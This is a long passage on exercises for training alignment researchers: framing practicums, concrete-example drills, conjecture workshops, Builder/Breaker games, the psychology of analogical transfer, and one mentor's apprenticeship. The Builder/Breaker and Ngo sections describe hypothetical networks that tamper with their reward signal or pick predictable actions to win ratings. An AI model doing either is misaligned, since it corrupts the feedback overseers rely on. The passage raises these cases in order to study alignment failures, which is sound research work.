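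Another participant couldn't decide whether lunch has an equilibrium, because someone who starts with a full plate might leave some food, and will fill the plate again tomorrow. The exercise became much easier when the participant realised that they could choose what was inside the system. If the food already on the table is inside, and cooking and digestion are outside, then lunch settles into empty plates and full stomachs. Someone running a restaurant would include deliveries and customers in the system, and would look for a steady stock of food. Wentworth replied with an example from economics. A price has a short-run equilibrium that balances current supply and demand, and a long-run one that it reaches as businesses open and close. Anyone analysing the short run has to treat those openings and closures as outside the system.

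This participant learned more from the failed attempt than most people could from three quick successes. Whether lunch is a stable equilibrium depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system, much as Flint had to include the room and the heater before he could say whether a thermostat optimizes.

For the bonus task, one participant considered the messiness of their apartment. They thought the mess settled at the level where more cleaning wasn't worth the effort, and that better storage would shift this level by making things easier to put away and to find again. A made-up example shows why better storage works better than one big clean-up. Suppose that each week the participant puts away a fifth of the things lying around and then leaves out 10 more. With 50 things out, they put away 10 and leave out 10, so the mess stays at 50. If they clear everything away one weekend, there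 will be 10 things out a week later and about 45 after ten weeks. But if better storage gets them to put away two-fifths each week, the mess settles at 25.

### A concrete example for every sentence

Wentworth's other exercise trains people to keep a prototypical example in mind, meaning a concrete, typical case of whatever someone is talking about. *MATS Models* (2022) describes it among the methods he tried on participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. He later came to think mentors should teach it first. The mentee picks a random technical paper from an unfamiliar field and reads the abstract, stopping after each sentence to describe a concrete case it might be about. The mentee guesses instead of looking up every unfamiliar term. A partner's main job is to complain when the example isn't concrete enough. Wentworth found that practically everyone is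 too polite about this, so he tells partners to overdo it. In a second version, one person explains an argument or concept while the other keeps demanding examples.

For instance, the abstract of *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) states, roughly, that transfer fell sharply when the "source analogs" and the "target" appeared in different contexts. A mentee who knows no psychology might guess that people learn something in one place and don't use it in another. The partner should ask who learned what, and where. If the mentee then suggests students who learn a method in class and forget it in an exam, the partner should ask what method. Eventually the mentee might describe a student who reads on Monday about two towns that ended their traffic jams by charging drivers at rush hour. On Tuesday, in another building, a stranger asks the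 student how a swimming pool could shorten its queues, and the student doesn't think of charging more at busy times.

The mentee can now check the rest of the abstract against this student. According to the next sentence, transfer improved when people read three stories and answered detailed questions about them, so the student needs to read about a third town and answer a question about what the towns had in common. The example can also mislead, because it puts a night between the reading and the question, while the original sentence is about a change of context, with or without a delay. A good partner would therefore ask whether the night matters.

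The physicist Richard Feynman had the same habit, and Wentworth quotes his account of it. When mathematicians told him a theorem, he imagined an object that fitted each condition as they stated it. A set became a ball, two disjoint sets became two balls, and the balls changed colour or grew hair as the conditions piled up. If the theorem did not hold for "my hairy green ball thing", he announced that it was false. Breen, O'Shea and Pfeiffer, in a paper on mathematics teaching, quote him as saying that he needed to be "carrying along in my mind a specific example and watching it go". The method is better at refuting claims than at confirming them, because one counterexample can disprove a theorem, but an example that obeys the theorem may just be a lucky choice.

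### A round on optimization

Wentworth also lists "optimization" and "agents" as frames for the three-examples exercise. For optimization, the mentee can borrow his description, elsewhere in *MATS Models*, of planning a party for ten people. If each guest could do any of 20 things, there are 20¹⁰ possible combinations, or about ten trillion, and the host wants one of them. The host is steering part of the world into a small part of its "state-space", the set of all the ways that part could be. Wentworth suggests that a system can do this only if its actions consistently "point in the same direction", so the party fails if, for example, the host sends half the guests a different date.

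A mentee might offer a sheepdog, a coin-sorting machine and the market for second-hand bicycles as examples. The sheepdog fits easily because the sheep can start anywhere in the field and still end up in the pen. A dog that chased half of them away from the gate would fail, as Wentworth's claim predicts.

The coin sorter seems to do even better. If each of 100 coins could land in any of four tubes, there are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible arrangements, and the machine reliably produces the correct one. But if someone drops a coin into the wrong tube, the machine leaves it there, while the dog goes back for a stray sheep. The mentee has to decide whether steering requires recovery from disturbances, as Flint's definition of optimization does.

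The bicycle market is more of a problem for Wentworth's claim. Buyers push the price of a given model down and sellers push it up, and it settles within a small part of the possible range that nobody was aiming for. Because these actions point in opposite directions, either the market isn't steering the price or the claim is false as stated. The mentee could answer that the market isn't a single system, but then they need to explain why a dog is one, when some of its neurons suppress others. They could also call the price a stable equilibrium and deny that anything is optimizing. That is reasonable, but they would then need to explain what "optimization" adds to "stable equilibrium".

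By this point the mentee is no longer practising recognition. The second of Wentworth's two reasons why the exercise might be valuable is that looking for unfamiliar examples leads people to borderline cases, where they find out which parts of an idea are essential. He says he doesn't know whether his workshops build lasting skills or how often people would need to repeat them.

### People rarely notice that an old example applies

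Wentworth's claim that noticing is the hard part has good experimental support. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet. Of 50 students who received no help, 8% found it. Another 47 first read a story about a general who couldn't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he sent small groups down many roads to arrive together. They could reread the story, and the instructions mentioned that it might help. Of this group, 76% found the solution.

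In a later experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones before they saw the puzzle. Eleven of the 12 who heard that one of the stories might contain a hint solved it, compared with 3 of the 15 who didn't hear this. Gick and Holyoak thought that perhaps only one of those 3 had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so the students without the hint could have used it but didn't think to try. Letting students work on the puzzle before they read the story didn't help them notice the connection either.

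The story also narrowed the range of solutions students proposed. In the first of these experiments, students who had read it proposed an average of 1.2 solutions besides the intended one, compared with 2.1 for students who had read no story. Only 2% of those who had read it suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of those who hadn't. This was harmless in an experiment where the intended solution was known, but a researcher who has just learned to see stable equilibria in every problem could miss a better idea this way.

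### Comparing examples

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak then looked for ways to make people notice the analogy. Reading one story did little good, even when students summarised it or also received a statement or diagram of the underlying principle. Students who read two stories and described how they were alike often worked out the principle themselves, and those who described it better were more likely to solve the new puzzle. Adding the statement or diagram worked well when students had two stories.

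Catrambone and Holyoak tested whether reading a second story or comparing the two stories helped students solve the tumour puzzle. Students read about the general and about a fire chief who had a ring of people throw buckets of water on a fire all at once. Without a hint, 47% of the 19 students who had to write down how the stories were similar solved the puzzle, compared with 16% of another 19 who read and summarised both stories but didn't compare them.

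This advantage nearly disappeared in the next experiment, in which students spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire between the stories and the puzzle. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories solved it without a hint, against 10% of those who hadn't. After a hint, the totals rose to 71% and 58%, so most of the students still remembered enough to solve it. Students did only slightly worse after a week than after half an hour, so Catrambone and Holyoak attributed the failure more to the change of context than to the passage of time.

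The researchers got much better results in their last experiment, where 23 students worked through three examples and answered detailed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods the examples shared. A week later, after some unrelated work, 74% solved the puzzle without a hint. The researchers had also reworded the puzzle to emphasise that the rays must arrive together. Every student received the detailed questions, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the third example, the questions or the new wording.

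Comparison has also helped novices learn to negotiate. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught them negotiation strategies using written cases. In the second of three experiments, novices who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two separately. In the third, the more help people received with the comparison, the more often they used the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) later called comparison the best-established way of getting people to apply an old pattern in a new setting, and described the evidence for alternatives such as self-explanation as inconsistent.

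Critics objected that stories about generals are artificial and that people draw distant analogies more readily in ordinary life. Trench and Minervino (2015) answered by using popular films their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to argue persuasively about a new situation with the same underlying structure as one of the films. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film in their argument. When only the structure matched, 30% did, so most people still missed the distant analogy.

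These experiments suggest two changes to Wentworth's exercise. He asks for three examples but doesn't ask the learner to compare them, although comparison is the step with the most evidence. A mentor could add a few minutes for comparison and ask pointed questions, such as "What pushes each system back?" General instructions to find similarities are less useful. When Catrambone and Holyoak let students choose their own similarities, the students often wrote about a hero who saves the day.

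The other change is the direction of the search. In the practicum, the learner is given the frame, stable equilibrium, and looks for a system that fits it, whereas in research the learner has the system and needs to think of the frame. Practicum participants have, in effect, already received the hint that made such a difference to Gick and Holyoak's students. To train or test noticing, a mentor should describe an unlabelled system a week later, during a conversation about something else, and see whether the mentee thinks of the frame unprompted.

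### Making examples or reading them

Wentworth's learners make up their own examples, while the students in these experiments mostly read examples that someone else had written. Mathematics teachers have long recommended making up examples, and Dahlberg and Housman (1997) gave some of the early evidence for this. In a small interview study, they introduced undergraduates to an invented concept, the "fine function", which equals zero at every whole number. Students who generated examples and thought about them tended to understand the concept better than those who memorised or reworded the definition.

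Generating examples could help by correcting wrong guesses. A typical first example is sin(πx), a wave that crosses zero at every whole number, and it suggests that all fine functions repeat themselves. A student who then tries x·sin(πx), whose waves keep getting taller, learns that they don't. The function that is zero everywhere is also fine, which refutes the natural guess that no polynomial can be fine. But Dahlberg and Housman's students chose their own approach, so the ones who generated examples may simply have been better at mathematics. The same doubt applies to two case studies by Alcock and Inglis (2008), in which the student who justified their answers more soundly also used a wide variety of examples.

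Iannone, Inglis and colleagues (2011), in *Does generating examples aid proof production?*, ran a fairer comparison, in which one group of undergraduates learned a new concept by generating examples while another read worked solutions to the same tasks. The first group was no better at writing proofs about the concept afterwards. In a second study, they found that students overwhelmingly generate examples by trial and error, and suggested that other strategies might teach more. They concluded that nobody understood the method well enough to recommend it to teachers.

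Both groups in the first study saw examples, so the result counts only against the extra effort of making them up, at least when the aim is to write proofs. Two of the tumour experiments address the same question, but neither settles it. In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 22 students came up with the general's solution themselves, and 41% of them then solved the tumour puzzle, compared with 76% of those who read the finished story. The students' own versions were often incomplete, and they had usually proposed several other plans too. In Catrambone and Holyoak's last experiment, 83% of the students who tried to solve the third example themselves solved the tumour puzzle a week later, compared with 64% of those who read it as a story. With only 23 students, that difference could easily be chance.

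None of these studies tested whether generating examples helps people do what Wentworth mainly wants from it, which is to recognise a frame in an unfamiliar place and find the limits of an idea. Still, the trial-and-error result is a useful warning that a mentee can produce three new examples of stable equilibrium by thinking of random objects until three fit, and learn little about why they fit. The ten students whom Breen and colleagues interviewed found example-generation tasks unfamiliar and sometimes difficult, but thought the tasks improved their understanding. Iannone and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that impression.

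No experiment seems to have tested the annoying partner. The closest evidence is from Catrambone and Holyoak, who gave some students general questions about the two stories and others very specific ones. Of those with the specific questions, 86% mentioned a useful part of the shared principle, compared with 26% of the rest. But some of the specific questions nearly gave the principle away, such as why it mattered that the soldiers arrived at the same time. Wentworth's partner, by contrast, isn't supposed to know the answer and can only keep asking for something more concrete.

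### Known patterns and missing concepts

A mentee who recognises stable equilibria everywhere is still using a concept that other people worked out long ago, but deconfusion sometimes requires a concept that nobody has yet. Some of the answers to Wentworth's challenge came closer to that than others. One participant described a dog that patrols a house for food. If someone feeds it, it licks their hand and goes back to its route. Wentworth pointed out that the dog returns to a cycle of states rather than a single state. The participant was looking for one pattern and found a related one, which mathematicians already call a limit cycle. Another participant deliberately looked for an example that didn't involve time and chose the shortest road from Chicago to New Orleans. It runs mostly south, and whenever it bends east or west it soon turns south again. This example works only if distance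 along the road can replace time, an idea that the marble example doesn't suggest.

A contributor called AllAmericanBreakfast went further and used Wentworth's format for a post about a frame that wasn't one of his, *Framing Practicum: Semistable Equilibrium*. It opens with the car race in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two drivers head for a cliff. Wentworth commented that he found the frame bizarre, which he meant as praise because he had never thought about anything quite like it, but that "semistable equilibrium" didn't seem quite the right description. Mathematicians already used the term for a state that a system returns to after a push in one direction but not the other. Wentworth could see that the examples had something in common before he was satisfied with any description of it, and finding such a description is a large part of deconfusion.

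The two skills overlap but are not the same. Both involve ignoring surface details and benefit from borderline cases. People who are good at recognising known frames will also find it easier to reduce a confusing question to something already understood, which is how Shimi describes most deconfusion. But recognising a frame means checking a case against an existing description, while someone forming a new concept has to write the description and decide which cases it should cover.

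The students in the 1983 experiments did some of this, because they worked out a principle that nobody had told them. However, Gick and Holyoak had picked the two stories because they shared that principle. A researcher who is confused about agency has examples such as thermostats, sheepdogs, companies and chess programs, and doesn't know which belong together, or whether any do. A mentor could imitate this by giving the mentee a dozen mixed cases to sort, without saying how many groups there are or what the groups are for. The mentor couldn't mark the result as right or wrong, but could add a thirteenth case and ask the mentee to predict, from the group it belongs to, how it will respond to being disturbed.

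## Exercises that turn an intuition or a plan into a precise question

Someone who groups thermostats with sheepdogs may be sure that the two have something in common but unable to say what. In Wentworth's conjecture workshop, participants start from a hunch like this and try to turn it into a mathematical claim. In Builder/Breaker, a game that Abram Demski adapted for deconfusion, players start from a plan and look for the words in it that nobody can define.

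### From a party to a conjecture

In the workshop Wentworth describes in *MATS Models*, one person has a hunch and a partner, the facilitator, helps put it into words. Wentworth's example, again the party for ten people, goes through five steps.

**A concrete story.** The host describes the party, and the facilitator asks what each phrase means physically. If the host talks about "coordinating" the guests, the facilitator keeps asking what that involves until the host says something like "typing ten invitations".

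**The concrete claim** is that the party fails unless all the invitations give the same time and place. Unlike the story, this claim could turn out to be false.

The general claim, which the bicycle market seemed to contradict, is that steering into a small part of a state-space requires actions that "point in the same direction". The facilitator asks the host to repeat this slowly, several times, and to say what kind of thing each important word refers to. A state-space is a set, and a small part of it is a subset. An action could be a choice from a list of options. "Direction" is harder to classify. Each action may have a direction of its own, or direction may be a relation between actions, as being a sibling is a relation between people.

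Wentworth's rough formal version is that many of the host's actions must score in the top few per cent on E[log P′(X)]. X is the resulting state of the world, P′ is a probability distribution over states in which the party succeeds, and E averages over whatever the host can't predict. An action scores well if it tends to produce states typical of a successful party.

For example, suppose each invitation names one of seven nights, and guests come when they are told to. Let P′ describe a successful Saturday party, at which each guest has a 94% chance of coming on Saturday and a 1% chance of coming on each other night by mistake. Using base-10 logarithms, an invitation for Saturday scores log 0.94, or about −0.03, and an invitation for any other night scores log 0.01, or −2. Ten Saturday invitations score about −0.3 in total, while five for Saturday and five for Friday score about −10.1, so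 the formula matches the story so far.

**Wiggling.** The pair now imagine changing the example in every way they can, and check that the formula allows the same changes. Wentworth compares this to picturing a geometry diagram moving to see which parts stay fixed. *Math That Clicks* similarly advises that the correspondence between concept and formula should run both ways.

The party example fails this check because the formula fixes the date, which the story left open. The host could just as well hold the party on Friday, but ten Friday invitations score −20, which is worse than inviting half the guests for the wrong night.

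An obvious repair is to let P′ cover a successful party on any of the seven nights, all equally likely. Ten Friday invitations and ten Saturday invitations then both score about −1.1, and the five-five split scores about −10.7. But the repair also changes the claim. Before the host has sent anything, every night scores the same, so the first invitation can't be in the top few per cent. The other nine have a best night only after the first has gone out for Friday. At least when any night will do, "direction" is therefore more like being a sibling, because it depends on the other invitations. Wentworth's concrete claim was that the invitations must be consistent with each other and with the host's objective, but the first formula measured only their consistency with the objective.

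The number of messages can vary too. A host who sends one group message gets everyone into the room with a single action, so the claim that many actions have to agree is false. One fix is to restrict the claim to systems that act many times. Another is to find a way of counting actions that doesn't depend on the email program. If anything is still vague, Wentworth says to go back to the concrete story.

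At the end, the pair have a formula, the story it came from and a list of the changes they tried. Another person can check the arithmetic and look for changes they missed. But the pair may not have a conjecture. Wentworth wrote, in a comment on a participant's account, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, that he had botched this workshop in one round and should have stressed that a conjecture needs both assumed properties and properties derived from them. Many participants formalized a concept and stopped there, so they had nothing to prove. The participant who wrote the account couldn't think of a suitable conjecture in time and used a statement that didn't really make sense.

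### Why the facilitator must not steer

At a minimum, a facilitator listens while someone explains their idea, much as programmers sometimes find their own mistakes by explaining their code to a rubber duck. A skilled facilitator also asks for examples, summarises what they have understood so far and restates the argument. But the facilitator is not allowed to suggest strategies, solutions or ways the idea could fail, or to argue about whether it is right.

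Wentworth's reason is that vague ideas are brittle, and a listener can easily replace one with a different idea by accident. Suppose the host is struggling to say that invitations have to agree with each other. A well-read facilitator says, "So you mean the host is maximizing expected utility." The host agrees, relieved to have a respectable phrase, and the two spend the next hour discussing a textbook idea instead of the host's own.

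Even a question can steer the other person, so during the wiggling the facilitator should ask what could change about the party rather than whether it could be on Friday, which gives away the discovery. Wentworth got the claim that turning an intuition into mathematics involves at most two people, with the second as facilitator, from Nate Soares, but he says the description of the facilitator's role is his own.

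Under this rule, a facilitator who sees a fatal flaw has to keep quiet about it, and the pair may end up with a precise statement of something false. That seems acceptable only if someone then tries to refute the statement, since a precise falsehood is easier to refute than a vague one.

### Builder and Breaker

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) takes its game from a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows. Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe, stating every assumption and making as few as possible. Breaker tries to refute the argument by looking for a plausible situation in which an assumption is false, or one in which every assumption is true and the plan still ends badly.

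Demski treats the game as cooperative. Both players want a plan that works, but one is responsible for not throwing out a good plan and the other for not accepting a bad one. A helpful Breaker therefore looks for counterexamples that defeat many similar plans at once. If Breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that suggests the informal plan is plausible and the players need to work out the details.

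In the ELK report, any counterexample counts, however improbable. Demski also allows Builder to argue that a plan will probably work, which addresses some people's concern that the ELK rule makes the game unsuitable for deconfusion. For example, if Builder assumes that at least one coin will come up heads, Breaker can answer that they might all be tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic, but with a billion coins Builder can ignore it.

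This relates to deconfusion because the same words keep causing trouble. Demski lists "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". He suggests playing the game with preventing an AI catastrophe as the goal, until the player has a vaguely plausible plan in plain English. The player then asks which terms need a stricter definition before anyone can judge the plan, tries to define them, and notes any other confusing concepts. This gives the mentee a reason to work on "agent" beyond the fact that it sounds important.

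Builder can sometimes avoid defining a term. Demski's example is the quantilizer, a proposed system that ranks the actions a person might take and picks at random from, say, the top 1%, instead of always taking the best one. Suppose one in a million of the actions people might take would be catastrophic. Even if all of these were in the top 1%, the system's chance of picking one would be only 1 in 10,000. That limit holds whatever "catastrophic" means, as long as people would take catastrophic actions that rarely. But if the system picks from the top millionth, the limit rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing, so Builder still has to specify how hard the system may optimize.

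### A short game about diamonds

In the comments on Demski's post, Alex Turner described a simple plan that makes a good practice game. Developers would train a neural network to imitate people, then reward it whenever it approaches a diamond. Builder claims that the network will come to want diamonds.

Breaker replies that the training fits another goal equally well. A network whose goal was high reward would also approach diamonds, until it found a way to tamper with the reward signal (wireheading). Demski regards this as one of the most important types of counterexample, because any feedback that fits the intended lesson also fits the goal of getting good feedback.

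Builder answers that a reward strengthens whatever part of the network led to the rewarded action, and doesn't automatically make the network want rewards. Early on, the network has a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training, so the reward strengthens the diamond concept. Builder has now stated an assumption that was hidden in the plan.

Breaker attacks the assumption by arguing that a large enough network might contain, by chance, a small part that already aims at reward and another that aims at diamonds. Either would lead the network to the diamond, so something else has to favour the one that aims at diamonds. Builder suggests that training will favour it because diamonds are simpler than a model of the training process, and Breaker asks what "simpler" means. Demski doubts that the obvious measures of simplicity help. The shortest program that fits a lot of data about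 our world may well include a model of that world, including the training process, and small circuits that do complicated tasks probably model the world too.

The players started with "Will the network want diamonds?" They now have a better question: under what conditions does training strengthen the pursuit of diamonds before any part of the network models the training process well enough to pursue reward? They still need to clarify "simpler" and "models the training process". A network that has read about machine learning knows something about training in general, but Turner distinguishes this from modelling its own training in detail, and the players haven't said how much detail is enough.

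A mentor can read the written record of the game, including the plan, each assumption, the counterexample that exposed it and the terms still undefined. The mentor can also see whether the mentee answered an objection or changed the subject.

### Turner's objection

Turner offered the diamond plan to criticize the game. In Turner's experience, players treat each speculative danger as established and design the next plan around it, until they consider only a small, contorted subset of the possible solutions. For example, a player hears that the network might tamper with its reward, concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning won't work, and starts inventing complicated schemes to prevent tampering. Turner preferred to ask what would make the danger real, and thought that experiments could answer much of this. For instance, researchers could find the concepts behind the decisions of a network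 trained by imitation, then observe which ones the rewards strengthen.

Demski replied that Builder is free to make this argument. Breaker's counterexample is a possibility that Builder has to deal with, not a prediction. If the alternatives start to look worse, players should also return to plans they had set aside. If an assumption is testable, Builder can test it next. But Demski admitted to a bias against such tests, because it is hard to know whether results from today's systems will apply to much more capable ones.

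Turner then accepted that the criticism applied to the game as Turner remembered people playing it, not as Demski described it. They still disagreed about the diamonds. Turner objected that Breaker's argument about a lucky subnetwork would work against any training signal, even a perfect one. Someone replied that this might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is so hard.

The concession matters less to a mentor than it did to Demski, because mentees will also play the game as people actually play it. A beginner who has just thought of a clever counterexample is likely to overrate it. As one safeguard, Builder can write next to each abandoned plan how likely the counterexample seems and what evidence would justify returning to the plan.

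### Whole plans and many players

Wentworth's "game tree of alignment" is a group exercise in which participants list strategies, ways each could fail, ways to patch the failures, ways the patches could fail, and so on. When the tree becomes too large to manage, they look for problems that appear on many branches. About 15 people did this as one huge nested list in a shared document. Wentworth found it delightfully chaotic, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He suggested that dedicated critics and a better way of organising the tree might help.

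The recurring problems are supposed to be the ones worth working on. Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends, and that they could find the central problems sooner by using the tree. His evidence is that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all reached ontology identification by different routes. This is roughly the problem of finding what in an AI system's picture of the world corresponds to the things people care about. He says Christiano got there within months of adopting the Builder/Breaker method, after years on other approaches. This is suggestive, but the three work in a small field and could share blind spots.

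In *How (not) to choose a research project*, however, a team of three whom Wentworth mentored report that their game tree gave little insight, because most criticisms applied to only one proposal and the arguments were mostly about whether a problem affected that proposal. They did better with a tree of problems, in which each branch led to further problems they would need to solve first. One recurring problem was that they had no adequate definition of some important concept, such as agency, optimization or value. Demski wants the same kind of result from Builder/Breaker.

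In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen advises beginners to break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those, along with some more from the literature. Benson-Tilsen recommends that they do this perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

Beginners should also mainly look for flaws in full proposals for a safe and useful AI, because otherwise they won't learn about "shell games", in which each part of a proposal can look fine because it leaves the difficulty to another part. For example, one researcher designs a safe goal and assumes that somebody else can make a system pursue it, while another works on making systems pursue a given goal and assumes that somebody else will supply a safe one. Demski similarly advises playing with the whole problem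 for a while before choosing a part of it.

After a proposal fails, Benson-Tilsen wants the mentee to generalize boldly, to a claim such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then look for a proposal that works without X. This reverses the exercise, because the mentee is now trying to refute a claim of impossibility. It also gives some protection against the habit Turner complained about, if the mentee really tries. Benson-Tilsen has worked on the problem for about ten years and has mentored others, but describes the success of that mentoring as unknown and warns that the advice comes without evidence or justification.

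### Ready-made problems

Mentors can borrow proposals from Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* instead of inventing their own. It lists several dozen tasks, each rated one to three stars for difficulty. Ngo warns that the ratings may be quite inaccurate because he hasn't tried to solve all the tasks.

Several exercises are Builder/Breaker games in which the Builder's proposal is already given. One concerns HCH, an attempt to formalize a person's enlightened judgement by imagining someone who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The mentee has to explain why an implementation might not be aligned and what assumptions would prevent that. In another, the mentee has to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants partly by watching them, doesn't solve the alignment problem. One reader followed the link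 to a suggested answer, found its relevance hard to see, and wrote a different one, so a Breaker can find the suggested answers useful to critique too.

Ngo also proposes a network with one output that chooses actions and another that predicts their long-term consequences. People rate the predictions. The mentee has to say what changes if the ratings adjust the whole network and not only the part that makes predictions, and what complications arise if the developers train the predictions by reinforcement learning. One possible answer is that a network trained as a whole could earn better ratings by choosing actions with predictable results. For example, a cleaning robot could stay in its cupboard all day because the outcome is easy to predict. Another is that people rate how good a prediction looks, which may differ from how accurate it is. These answers replace the vague question "Is this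 proposal safe?" with two narrower ones: what can the training change, and what can the raters check?

Other tasks require a measurable definition. Researchers had tested whether a network plans ahead by checking whether it performs better with more time to think, and Ngo asks for a different test. A mentee has to decide what planning would look like from the outside and turn that into an experiment someone else could run.

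The workshops described in *Content and Takeaways* included an exercise with an imaginary computer that finishes any program within microseconds. Participants chose a task, such as working out what a user means by an instruction in English, and wrote a program for it. They could leave a function blank with a note to figure it out later, but Wentworth encouraged them to work out its inputs and outputs. Since speed doesn't matter on this computer, the blank functions mark the places where the writer doesn't know what to compute. The participant who wrote the account couldn't get started, so the exercise may require more background than the instructions suggest.

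Vivek Hebbar, a mentor on the same programme as Wentworth, wrote a similar set of problems. According to *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, they are good for getting people to notice and articulate their confusions. Applicants who wanted to work with Hebbar and Soares had to answer them, so the problems were useful for selection as well as practice.

### Formalizing too early, or never

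All these exercises put some pressure on the mentee to write down a definition, and the mentee may do so too soon. Suppose an engineer wants an intercepted signal to reveal nothing about a secret number, and decides that "reveals nothing" means zero correlation. Let the secret be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the signal be its square. The correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who sees a 0 knows the secret, and one who sees a 1 has only two possibilities left. The engineer could prove many correct theorems about correlation without noticing that zero correlation doesn't guarantee secrecy.

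*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (Shimi, 2021) calls the impulse behind this "obsessive formalization". A researcher rushes to an improvised definition, is relieved to be doing mathematics again, and studies the definition instead of the concept. Shimi admits doing this with goal-directedness, in a post whose flaw Wentworth pointed out. He had also written a post arguing that he didn't really need to look at the concept's applications, and later decided that this was wrong too.

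Some of Shimi's remedies would make good exercises. One is to imagine that a definition has already failed and look for where it went wrong. Shimi tried this on a measure of goal-directedness by searching for cases in which a goal and its opposite got almost the same score. Another is to build several toy models that contradict each other, which makes it harder to get attached to any of them. Scott Garrabrant told Shimi that he deliberately keeps his own ideas vague for a long time, until they settle into a final formal shape.

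Shimi also warns against borrowing standards from mathematics, and he prefers an accurate definition to an elegant one. Most of the successful formal deconfusions he lists need little beyond basic probability, set theory or symmetry arguments, so newcomers who think they must first master the most abstract mathematics may put off the work needlessly.

Wentworth (2022) says in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* that vague arguments are relatively easy to make, and that most of the value and difficulty lies in operationalizing the concepts in them. He thinks some people never get past the abstract stage, while others settle on the first definition they find. Shimi likewise thinks his own warning about formalizing could harm philosophers and most social scientists, and tells them to build more mathematical models.

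Writing definitions in prose doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Are Circular Definitions A Problem?* advises people who aren't doing any mathematics to drop their definitions and give a few examples instead, especially if they think the definitions make them rigorous. A mentor could ask either type of mentee for a case where their definition gives an answer they don't like. Someone who formalized too early may find one quickly, because they hadn't looked for one before. Someone who never formalizes may not find one, because their definition doesn't give a definite answer about anything.

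To avoid both errors, Wentworth defines the concept for one use at a time and then tries to unify the results. In a comment on Shimi's post, he said that he generally doesn't expect a good result from fewer than three uses, and that the uses should be as different as possible. He compared this to finding a point on a map by taking bearings from several places.

Different attempts to define a concept may not lead to a single definition. Shimi told Wentworth that there isn't always a "right" operationalization, and that researchers can fall in love with a neat one and stop seeing what it misses. Wentworth replied that when there is no right one, the concept was usually confused in the first place. That could be true of "optimization", which Yudkowsky and Filan defined differently because they wanted to do different things. But his view is hard to test, since every failure to find a single definition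 counts as evidence of confusion. A mentee who ends up with three definitions and can't merge them can still show someone else each definition, its intended use, and a case where the definitions give different results.

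## How mentors have run this training and what they reported

Wentworth tested about half of his exercises on one person, Aysajan, a faculty member at a Canadian business school. In 2021 Aysajan asked on LessWrong whether anyone doing interesting work would take him on as an apprentice. He had a doctorate in operations research but felt he lacked the knowledge and guidance to do original research in AI. Wentworth had been hoping to find an apprentice and accepted him. About three weeks in, Wentworth described the plan in *The Apprentice Experiment*.

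### An apprenticeship with no test at the end

Wentworth wanted to train a researcher instead of finding a ready-made one, partly because people with all the necessary skills are rare. Suppose research takes five skills, and one person in ten has each of them. If the skills are unrelated, an employer would have to test about 100,000 people to find one who has all five. If each skill takes six months to learn, a teacher could train such a person in two and a half years. A sixth skill would raise the number of people to test to a million but add only six months of training. Real skills tend to go together, so finding such a person is somewhat easier than this calculation suggests. The argument also assumes that people can learn each skill, and Flynn doubted that they could learn disentanglement.

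To test the training fairly, Wentworth planned to filter applicants lightly and then choose one at random. He instead chose the only person who had asked, and noted that asking in public takes courage that other apprentices might lack. A commenter on the post had trained an apprentice who became world-class in a completely different field, but had selected that person more strictly, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the training.

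Wentworth thought an apprenticeship would work better than a course because experts no longer notice some of the skills they use and so can't explain them. Students can learn these skills by watching the expert work, trying it themselves and getting feedback, ideally every day. He also hoped for the gains Benjamin Bloom found from one-to-one tutoring, which beat other teaching by about two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above roughly 98% of the comparison group. Unlike Bloom, who could give both groups the same test, Wentworth had no test to give his students.

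He chose not to use proxy measures of success. He expected the result to be obvious if the project went as well as he hoped, and he didn't want proxies that missed what he cared about. Bad proxies are a real danger, but his plan would have made a modest improvement hard to distinguish from none.

Wentworth and Aysajan mostly avoided alignment, which Wentworth considered hard to practise on. Aysajan looked for systems other than probability that satisfy the assumptions behind Bayes' rule, read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems, and worked with Wentworth on a model of a change in India's farm subsidies. They also did writing exercises and listed hard problems, partly by asking which magic powers Aysajan would like to have. Shimi commented that he was curious whether Aysajan would learn deconfusion, which Shimi expected to be a fundamental part of solving problems that nobody understands.

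When someone later asked how it had gone, Wentworth replied that the practice loop on hard problems never really got going. He thought he had given Aysajan too much freedom and should have assigned problems, at least early on, and left choosing them until later. He had also taught things in the wrong order. They started with technical material, mostly through framing exercises, and Wentworth realised only late on that Aysajan lacked the habit of keeping a prototypical example in mind. He now believes this habit dramatically increases what people get out of technical study.

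Wentworth drew these conclusions from teaching one student, Aysajan. They are useful because they are specific and unflattering, but Wentworth didn't report what Aysajan could do at the end that he couldn't at the start.

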